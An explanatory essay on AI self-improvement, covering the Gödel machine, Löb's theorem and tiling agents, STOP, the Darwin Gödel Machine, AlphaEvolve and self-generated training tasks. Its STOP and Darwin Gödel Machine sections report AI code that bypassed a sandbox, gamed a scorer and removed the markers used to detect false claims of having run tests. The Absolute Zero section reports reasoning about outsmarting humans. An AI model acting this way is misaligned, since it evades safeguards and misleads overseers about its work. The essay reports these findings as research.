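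Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

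It is also unclear how much help the model had. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has not published the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. Two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. The model may also have had less help than it seems, since some of the problems were so specialised that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

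The Lean proofs alone are strong evidence that AI systems can produce new mathematics at research level. But none of this mathematics is about the model that produced it. A prover could in principle analyze its own code, and a design from 2003 specifies how such a machine would work.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. "Worthwhile" has an exact meaning. At each moment *t* the machine's utility is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, which ends at *T*:

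u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

where r is the reward at each step and E stands for the expected value. The time and effort the machine spends on searching for proofs count as costs. The machine then works as follows:

1. It starts with a program *p*, which contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and *p* itself.
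2. The searcher generates pairs, each with a replacement program and an attempted proof about it. Every line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines.
3. The machine checks whether the last line proves that switching to the replacement at a certain moment gives higher utility than keeping *p*.
4. If it does, and the moment has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the replacement, which can change any part of *p*, including the proof searcher.
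5. If a proof searcher is still in place afterwards, it continues with step 2.

A program can contain a full description of itself for the same reason a quine can print itself, so step 1 is not circular.

Schmidhuber proves that, provided the axioms are consistent, the machine doesn't miss a much better improvement by adopting the first small one it finds. It switches only when switching now has higher utility than keeping *p*. Keeping *p* includes continuing to search, so its utility already takes into account any better replacement that the searcher might find later.

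Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, and the search for proofs alone would be a major obstacle. The searcher in Schmidhuber's paper tries short programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them according to their length. If there are K possible instructions, a program of length *l* gets a share of K⁻ˡ. Suppose the right program has 20 instructions, chosen from a set of ten, and would take one second to run. The searcher gives it one part in 10²⁰ of its time, so it needs about 10²⁰ seconds to finish it, which is more than 200 times the age of the universe. Schmidhuber's theorem that this search has the best possible order of complexity is correct, but order of complexity leaves out constant factors, including this factor of 10²⁰. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher would have to find the proof for that first replacement.

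A trained prover such as AlphaProof searches far better than this, so a modern Gödel machine could start with one, but it would still lack suitable axioms. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast, since over a long life the gain clearly outweighs a brief interruption. Most improvements to a language model are harder to prove. Whether a new training method gives a better model depends on trillions of tokens of text and billions of weights, and nobody knows axioms from which the answer would follow, so developers find out by training the model and testing it.

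Proof also has a limit in principle. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with rules a computer can check, and with enough arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore any improvement, however large, whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much in such a case either, but people often adopt improvements without proof because a test has convinced them. Today's systems that rewrite their own code also rely on tests.

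### Offspring that prove more than their parents

*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann's design already allowed a machine to build offspring that could do more than the machine itself. Myhill's 1964 result, that a machine can build a successor that proves more theorems, applies this idea to proof and sounds like recursive self-improvement.

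A simple version of the construction starts with a theory T₀, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. The first machine lists everything that follows from T₀. It builds an offspring with one additional axiom, "T₀ is consistent", which means that T₀ never leads to a contradiction. The offspring's own child has yet another axiom, and so on:

- T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"
- T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent"
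- T₃ = T₂ + "T₂ is consistent"

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. T₀ therefore can't prove "T₀ is consistent", but T₁ can, in one line. T₁ also proves everything T₀ does, because it keeps all of T₀'s axioms. If T₀'s axioms are true, so is every new axiom, and each generation proves strictly more than the one before.

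Building the offspring takes no ingenuity. All the machines can share the same program except for a number *n* that determines which theory each one uses. The parent copies its program, as a quine does, and adds one to *n* in the copy.

This also shows why the offspring is no better at finding proofs. It has the same search method as its parent and one more axiom to try at every step, so it usually won't prove the old theorems any sooner. Some old theorems have much shorter proofs in the stronger theory, but the machine still has to find them. The new theorems are mostly statements about consistency and its consequences, and few mathematicians are stuck because they lack these. AlphaProof, by contrast, kept the same axioms throughout its training and improved only through better search.

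Myhill's result therefore disproves the claim that a machine can never build one that surpasses it in any respect. It does not support the idea of an intelligence explosion, because "proves more" refers to the theorems a machine would list if it ran forever. A prover with a fixed amount of time may not reach the additional ones.

### Can a machine prove that its successor is safe?

Suppose a machine builds a better prover and must verify it before handing over control. The parent reasons in a theory T. Its successor also uses T but thinks faster, and it acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The parent has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. This seems a modest requirement, since both use the same theory.

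A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 limits what the parent can prove about its successor. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. So the parent can't prove that the successor's conclusion about an action would be right unless the parent can prove the action safe by itself. It would have to examine every action in advance, which would leave little point in having a successor.

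The theorem follows from Gödel's result in a few steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove P.
3. A contradiction in the enlarged theory would amount to a proof of P in T. By proving that no such proof exists, the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. According to Gödel, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent.
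5. T together with "P is false" therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

A parent with stronger axioms can prove that a successor with weaker ones is reliable. In the sequence above, T₁ can prove that T₀ is right whenever T₀ proves that a given computation will never go wrong. But a machine that starts with T₅ and requires such a guarantee has to give each successor a weaker theory, so the line reaches T₀ after five generations. In Myhill's sequence, each child has stronger axioms than its parent, but no parent can prove that its child's axioms are even consistent.

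The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty. Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites that it affects. Such a proof may be easy if the rewrite only swaps in a faster subroutine with the same output. But if the benefit depends on a new proof searcher reaching true conclusions, Löb's theorem limits what the old searcher can prove.

Researchers who want AI systems to keep their goals through many rounds of self-modification call this the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that they call an agent "tiling" if it builds similar or slightly better versions of itself that then do the same, like a pattern of tiles. They hope to show that a property such as a safe goal survives every step.

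The simplest way around this is to keep the logic fixed. The parent then checks only that the successor contains the same proof checker and obeys it. It takes the soundness of T for granted, as mathematicians do with their axioms. This rules out improvements to the logic. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* suggests a similar restriction, in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI below it becomes very powerful, and doubts that the Löbian obstacle has to be solved first.

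Another approach gives up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recalls Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. An agent that is 99 percent confident in its successor's judgement can hand over control without a proof, but accepts some risk each time. If the risks are independent, a chain of 100 such handovers succeeds only about 37 percent of the time.

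Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows how a machine could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Their algorithm works like a market in which simple trading programs bet on these statements. The prices serve as its probabilities, and it sets them so that no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Over time, its current probabilities come to match what it expects its later, better-informed probabilities to be. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this form of trust in a future self. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

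Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving, by its own standards, that an equally strong successor will always be right, but it doesn't prevent self-improvement. A developer or an AI system that doesn't require a proof can build the successor anyway, and AI companies release models based on tests. The theorem is therefore mainly a problem for people who hoped to use mathematics to make self-improvement safe.

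### What to ask of a new theorem

Whether an AI's proof has anything to do with self-improvement depends on whether the theorem was about the system's own code or training, and on whether anyone, including the system itself, used the result to change the system. How the result was used matters even if the theorem wasn't about the system, because a theorem can be useful for building AI without being about AI.

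Both answers appear to be no for most of the 2026 results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers two of Erdős's problems about graphs, among other subjects, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists geometry, group theory and cryptography among the fields in which GPT-6 Astra produced results. Proving these theorems showed what the models can do but did not change the models.

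A result that OpenAI announced on 26 October is a harder case because it is about algorithms. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns problems such as 3-SAT, where the task is to choose "yes" or "no" for each of many variables so that a long list of conditions holds. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI says its model found an algorithm that breaks this limit. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis, are examining the proof, and that both the text and a Lean version are public.

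If the algorithm is correct, it might one day speed up some of the software that developers use to design chips or check programs. The result is not about the model's own code, and the proof alone doesn't establish a practical gain. The theorem describes how the running time grows as problems become very large, so the new method could still be slower than existing ones at every size that occurs in practice. It would count as a step in self-improvement only if someone built it into the software that trains or runs the model and measured a benefit. Google has reported that algorithms from AlphaEvolve speed up the training of its own models, but AlphaEvolve writes and tests programs instead of proving theorems.

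## How to judge a system that writes its own code

People say that AI is writing its own code when AlphaEvolve works on Google's training software, when an agent edits its own tools, and when a model writes most of a company's software. Judging such a claim requires knowing whose code the system wrote and what that code changes.

### Four meanings of "its own code"

A model that writes a payment page for an online shop is writing code for someone else's product, and the model itself doesn't change. An agent can also edit its own harness, or write code for the pipeline that trains its successor, such as a program that selects training text. Pipeline code doesn't change the agent, but it may make the next model cheaper or better.

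The most radical change a system could make would be to its own weights. Nobody can write better weights by hand, so the system would have to write training data or a training program, start the training, and then run on the new weights.

| What the system writes | What changes | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Code for someone else's product | The product | Working code, and a record of what the model wrote and what people wrote |
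| Code in its own harness | The agent's tools and habits | The old and new harness, run with the same model on tasks that played no part in the editing |
| Code in the pipeline that trains its successor | The cost or quality of the next model | Two training runs that differ only in that code |
| Changes to its own weights | The model | Weight files from before and after, a log showing that the system made the change, and better scores on new tasks |

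Even the evidence in the last row wouldn't establish recursive self-improvement, which also requires the changed system to be better at making the next change. In most experiments so far, the system has edited its harness, because editing a text file takes seconds and training a large model takes months.

### STOP, a program that improves itself

An early experiment tested whether a language model could improve the program that calls it. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a scoring function u, a first solution s and a language model L. It asks the model for better versions of s, scores them with u, and returns the best one:

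s′ = I(u, s, L)

An improver is also a piece of text, so it can take the place of s. The only thing missing is a score for improvers. STOP uses the average score û that an improver reaches on a set of ordinary tasks. In each round, the current improver works on its own text:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The main task was to find a hidden rule. Each example is a string of ten bits with a label that depends on whether the sum of an unknown subset of the bits is odd or even, and some labels are wrong. With GPT-4 as the model, average scores on new examples rose over one to three rounds. One improved version of the improver also beat the original on five new tasks. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on 3-SAT, the yes-or-no puzzles from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on a difficult assignment problem.

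With weaker models, performance got worse. GPT-3.5's average score fell, and only 3 of its 25 runs gained at least 3 percent. Each round uses the improver from the round before, so a bad edit also damages the tool that makes the next edit, and errors can compound as well as gains.

The experiment also showed how a program can raise its score without getting better. The scoring code divided the number of correct predictions by the total. One generated program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape and was scored at over 1,000 percent accuracy. This can happen when the software compares every prediction with every answer. With 30 predictions, it would make 900 comparisons, find about 450 matches by chance, and report 450/30, or 1,500 percent.

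GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed a protective sandbox in 0.42 percent of 10,000 attempts to improve the original improver. An explicit warning did not lower the rate. The comments in the code usually gave efficiency as the reason for the bypass.

Zelikman and colleagues do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4's weights never changed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats four steps:

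1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. This produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the best agents go on to a total of 200.
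4. The outer program adds the new agent to the archive if it still works and can edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The successful edits were ordinary engineering changes, such as letting the agent view selected lines instead of a whole file, or having it make several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

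Chance can't explain a gain of this size. On 200 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Choosing the best of 80 agents by their scores exaggerates the result somewhat, but not by 30 points. The evolved harness also helped models that weren't used to develop it. Replacing the original harness with the evolved one raised the share of tasks solved from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini.

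To test whether better agents also made better edits, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. It improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence of recursion in a modest sense. The archive also helped. A version without it, which always edited the latest agent, did worse because one bad edit hampered everything that followed. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

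All the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for these edits. Its weights stayed frozen, and the agents could not edit the outer program either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later system could rewrite its own training script, but they did not try it. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still performed worse than the best proprietary agents.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to correct a fault in its agents, which sometimes claimed to have run software tests when they had not. One descendant achieved a perfect score without fixing the fault, by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect false claims. A process that keeps whatever scores well will also keep such tricks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes one precaution, used in a system called AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after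 a hidden evaluation.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to replication than STOP, because its agents have descendants that inherit changes and compete to reproduce. But an outer program chooses each parent, starts it and stores its offspring, much as a breeder would, and without that program there would be no new agents. Every agent calls the same model, so only the harness has descendants.

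### What the successors added

An agent that scores well at programming may still produce poor offspring. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could simulate a Gödel machine. Real systems have to estimate these values from the few descendants they have tested.

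Other successors changed how or when an agent edits itself. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed that earlier systems usually based each edit on a single failed attempt. Their agents also compare attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task. The paper proves that this finds good agents faster, but the proof assumes that the benefits of separate edits add up, and in real software one edit can make another useless.

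Scores can rank methods of self-improvement only if every system uses the same model and the same tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists 56.7 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3 percent for a later system on the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but the later system used a model from Alibaba's newer Qwen3.6 family. The best harness from the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 33.0 percent with one model and 59.5 percent with another, a wider gap than the one between its two successors.

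The Darwin Gödel Machine worked on code, and an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing its own program. Getting better at writing poetry probably wouldn't help an agent do that. People also designed the step that turns test results into instructions for the next edit, and the agents could not change it. The most informative successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), addresses these limits by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that edits the agent into one program and letting the agent rewrite both.

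One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The new system's median score on papers set aside for testing rose from 0 to 71 percent, while a reviewer agent built by people scored 63 percent. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 59 percent, which was not significantly worse than the new system's score. On programming tasks, the new system did about as well as the old one.

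Another experiment measured how well hyperagents could improve other agents. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and froze the part that does the editing. Each editor then had 50 rounds to produce better agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. Its score was the gain of the best agent over the one it started with. The original editor had a median gain of zero, and agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no gain. The evolved hyperagents made large gains. They had acquired general aids such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked, and a control experiment traced nearly all of the benefit to the editing part.

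This is better evidence of recursion than a rising test score because self-editing produced a better editor, and the skill carried over to another subject. It does not show that progress speeds up. Zhang and colleagues note that the models were frozen and that people had fixed the tasks and evaluation method, and they say self-accelerating improvement remains unproven.

Some newer designs also change the model's weights. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle in which the model and harness develop together, and describes a related system, Harness X v3, that combines edits to the harness with reinforcement learning. These systems still rely on a training method that people designed. Models can also be trained on data they write themselves, which raises the separate question of who checks the data.

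### AlphaEvolve and the training of Google's models

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user provides, but doesn't edit its own harness (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user marks the parts of the program that may change and supplies an evaluator, which runs each new version and scores it. AlphaEvolve picks a promising version from its database, gives it to Google's Gemini models with some earlier attempts and their scores, and asks for changes. It then applies the changes, scores the result and stores it for later rounds.

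AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four tables by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two tables that needs 7 multiplications instead of 8. A four-by-four table is a two-by-two table of smaller tables, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method with 48, which also works for complex numbers. The reduction grows with larger tables, because they can be split in the same way repeatedly. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds of splitting would need about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, though additions and moving data also take time.

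AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini through a separate improvement to a kernel, not through this discovery. A kernel is a low-level program, and this one decides how to cut a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suit Google's chips. AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for choosing the size of the pieces, not the arithmetic. It developed the rule on half of a collection of real examples, and the researchers tested it on the other half. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule that experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent.

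AlphaEvolve used Gemini to optimise a kernel in the code that trains later Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, so there is a feedback loop. But one pass through it cut training time by 1 percent, and people decided which kernel to optimise and whether to use the result.

The human contribution can be large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. If the evaluator is poorly designed, a program can satisfy it without solving the problem. Google DeepMind's figures for time saved are also rough. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve reduced the work on the kernel from several months to days, but the company's announcement from the same week, *AlphaEvolve* (2025),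 says the work originally took weeks.

By 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, which had previously taken people months, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google made it generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the launch post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

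Similar tools exist outside Google. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's system made a kernel for production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Restricting access to AlphaEvolve would therefore not stop others from using this method.

### Why a 23 percent gain became 1 percent

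The two figures for the Gemini kernel reveal how much of the training time it took up. Let the old training time be 1, the kernel's share of it f, and the kernel's new speed s times the old one. The rest of the training still takes 1 − f, and the kernel now takes f/s, so

time saved = f − f/s = f(1 − 1/s)

With a saving of 0.01 and s = 1.23,

0.01 = f(1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.187f

and f is about 0.053. The kernel accounted for roughly 5.3 percent of the training time. If "23 percent faster" means that the kernel took 23 percent less time, the share is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3 percent. The reported saving is also a round number. A true value between 0.5 and 1.5 percent would put the share between 2.7 and 8 percent on the first reading.

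The other 95 percent or so of the training ran no faster than before, which limits what any further work on this kernel could achieve:

| Speed of the kernel | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 1.0 percent |
| Twice as fast | 2.7 percent |
| Ten times as fast | 4.8 percent |
| Instantaneous | 5.3 percent |

This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also explains why repeatedly speeding up the same kernel saves less time with each improvement. After the first improvement, the kernel takes up only about 4.4 percent of the shorter training run. Another 23 percent speed-up would save 0.8 percent of the training time, and a third would save 0.7 percent.

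Small gains can still add up. Cutting the remaining training time by 1 percent 69 times would halve it. But most of those savings would have to come from other parts of the system, and people or AI systems would have to find them. A developer whose software is less optimized may gain much more at once, which could explain part of Klarna's result.

Cutting 1 percent from a three-month training run saves less than a day. The developer can finish earlier with a model that is no better, or spend the saved time on more training. Planning the run, preparing the data and testing the finished model still take as long as before.

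### What the developers' percentages count

The most widely quoted evidence that AI builds itself is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. Google puts its own share at 75 percent. Both companies produced their own figures, and both sell the models in question. The figures also measure volume, so a thousand lines of routine tests count a hundred times as much as ten lines that change how a model learns.

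A high share of AI-written code doesn't even show that people write less. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes another Anthropic figure, that a typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now produces 800. If Claude writes 80 percent of them, the engineer still writes 160, more than before. If Claude writes 90 percent, the engineer writes 80, fewer than before. In both cases, most of Claude's code adds to the engineer's earlier output rather than replacing it.

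Such figures also change meaning as people repeat them. Goldstein writes that Claude could run its "operating code" 52 times faster than eleven months earlier. The number comes from Anthropic's speed-up test and refers to a small model's training program, not to Claude's own code.

Even if Claude wrote 100 percent of the merged code, that would not show replication, because the code doesn't contain Claude's weights. It also wouldn't show that Claude had improved, since writing code doesn't change the weights. The percentage mixes several of the four meanings, because an AI company's software includes customer products, harnesses and training programs. To support a claim about self-improvement, Anthropic would have to report how much of the training code Claude wrote and how much that code improved the next model.

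A serious counterargument is that the volume of code matters even if every line is routine. Routine programming used to take up so much of researchers' time that it limited how many ideas a team could try. A model that writes the code removes that limit, so the team can run more experiments and may build a better successor sooner.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because Amdahl's law applies to people too. If programming took half of a researcher's week, a model that did all of it instantly would at most double the researcher's output. Choosing what to try, checking the code and waiting for experiments to finish would then fill the week. Checking the code could take longer than before, because there would be more of it. The percentage of AI-written code doesn't measure any of this. A better measure would be the time from an idea to a tested result, which falls only if the rest of the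 work keeps up with the programming.

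## How to judge a system that sets its own training tasks

The agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code, but they practised on programming problems that people had collected. Good problems are expensive to write, and a model learns little from a collection it can already solve. Some researchers therefore let the model invent its own exercises. It is tempting to say that such a system teaches itself, but how much of the teaching it does depends on four questions:

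1. Who supplies the tasks?
2. Who supplies the answers that the system learns from?
3. Who or what checks the answers?
4. Who sets the goal, including what makes a task worth attempting?

A language model first trains on text, nearly all of which people wrote. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, people write the problems, the model writes the answers, and software checks them. AlphaGo Zero produced its own games, but the rules of Go determined who won, and engineers set winning as the goal.

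A system that supplies more of the four is more independent, but it doesn't necessarily learn better. If it sets its own tasks, it may spend time on useless ones. If it also checks its own answers, it may train on its mistakes, and nothing inside the loop will reveal them.

### AM and Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that chose its own research topics in mathematics. Each of its concepts was a short program in the language Lisp. Lenat also wrote many heuristics, or rules of thumb, for AM to use in proposing tasks and judging whether results were interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, worked on the most promising one, and added interesting results to its stock of concepts, which could lead to new tasks.

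*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs how AM got from lists to numbers. Lenat had given AM a definition of equal lists. In essence, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements match and the remainders of the lists are equal. Without the condition that the first elements match, the definition tests only whether the lists have the same length. AM found this weaker concept and then replaced every element with the same symbol, T, so that all lists of one length became identical. A list of three Ts could then serve as the number three.

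AM went on to arithmetic. It found that some numbers could be factorised only into a pair, and so arrived at the prime numbers. It then restricted addition to primes and, from the sums, generated the conjecture that every even number is a sum of primes, which is essentially Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. Haase recalls that AM seemed to bring superintelligent machines "to our doorstep" with amazingly simple methods.

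But AM ran out of good ideas because it needed new heuristics for the new fields it entered and couldn't find any. Lenat expected to solve this by having AM explore heuristics too. In *EURISKO* (1983), however, he reported that the same small edits that turned one useful mathematical concept into another almost always turned a useful heuristic into a useless or harmful one. His explanation was that a small change to a Lisp definition often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related, whereas Lisp and heuristics are not.

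The following year, Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that how a program represents its concepts is crucial to what it can discover. They also asked where the meaning of such discoveries "really resides". AM, for example, had produced lists of Ts that Lenat himself named "Numbers".

Eurisko, AM's successor, used a language designed for heuristics. The language spread each rule over dozens of labelled slots, so a small edit usually gave another sensible rule. For example, under one rule Eurisko split any list of tasks that was more than four times as long as the average, and the rule still makes sense if "four" is changed to "six". Eurisko's heuristics could therefore work on other heuristics, and Lenat reports that it found some powerful new ones. Eurisko also designed a fleet for the war game Traveller and won the 1981 tournament, though the journalist George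 Johnson notes that it had some help from Lenat.

Eurisko improved itself in the sense that it changed the rules that guided it. Lenat had also stored its control code in a form that it could edit, but he writes that its attempts to do so "always resulted in bugs".

Haase adds a second explanation for why AM stalled. A hundred concepts can combine in 10,000 ordered pairs, and if a program can combine the products in turn, the next round has a hundred million pairs. But the heuristic that led AM to numbers recognised only a few simple changes to lists and couldn't do anything further with the numbers it had made, and AM used it exactly once. It is hard to say which explanation matters more. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because researchers had not run the follow-up studies that would have shown why it succeeded and failed.

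### The modern loop

Today's systems replace Lenat's judgement of what is interesting with a measure of difficulty. A typical system repeats three steps:

1. The model proposes a task, often after seeing a few earlier ones.
2. Software rejects the task if it is malformed.
3. The model practises on the task by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a verifier marking its attempts, and earns a second reward if the task was of suitable difficulty.

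In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a loop around small programs. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds one, so input 3 gives output 7. The system hides one of these parts, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from examples and a short description. Python runs the program to get the correct output, so the model can set a problem without knowing the answer. The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

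If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing a task is

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

With eight attempts, a task that the model solves four times gets a reward of 0.5, one that it solves once gets 0.875, and one that it never solves gets zero. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the model solves only once.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that specialised in code. Its average on coding benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent, and its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although it had practised only on programs. Its combined score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. But the earlier model started from the general version of Qwen. When Absolute Zero also started from that version,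 it scored 46.8, below the earlier model's 48.6, which suggests that problems selected by people were still useful.

Learning to set better tasks also contributed less than the method's name suggests. When the researchers trained the general version only to solve tasks, its score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, about four fifths of the gain from training it to both set and solve them. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

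A version built on Meta's Llama model sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few passages like this are weak evidence of a plan, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system that sets its own tasks still needs oversight.

Theorem provers have an even stricter verifier. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trains one model both to make conjectures and to prove them. The model sees a theorem, its proof and one lemma, a smaller result that the proof uses, and proposes a related statement. It then attempts many proofs, which Lean checks. A conjecture goes into further training only if the model proved it in at most a quarter of its attempts, with a proof that uses the same lemma. Filters also remove inelegant conjectures.

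After 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5 percent of the statements in a collection called LeanWorkbook. The previous best result, from a method that practised only on the given statements, was about 13 percent. At one stage of a related experiment, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements were correct, so practising on them taught the model almost nothing. But it could prove at least 47 percent of its own conjectures, and it learned from these easier exercises much as AlphaProof learns from variants of a hard problem.

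*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage and writes text for its own training. This text, called a "self-edit", sometimes includes training settings. A training program uses it to update the model's weights. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage, and its score becomes the reward for writing the self-edit. After training with this reward, the share of correct answers rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent, and the model's own material worked better than material from OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1.

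SEAL changes its own weights, which most agents that rewrite code don't do. But people decide how the text it writes changes those weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, while SEAL and the paper's own follow-up experiments allow only data and settings for a fixed update procedure.

| System | Tasks | Answers | Check | Goal |
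|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | AM, from Lenat's starting concepts | AM | Lenat's rules about what is interesting | Lenat |
| Absolute Zero | The model | The model | Python | The researchers |
| STP | People and the model | The model | Lean | The researchers |
| SEAL | People, who supply passages and questions | The model, which also writes study material | Scores on those questions | The researchers |

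### How long the improvement lasts

Many such loops stop improving early, though nothing in their design requires it. *R-Diverse* (2026) reran an earlier system called R-Zero, which also starts without human problems. On a 4-billion-weight model, R-Zero's mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) tested a different method for six rounds and found little improvement after the third.

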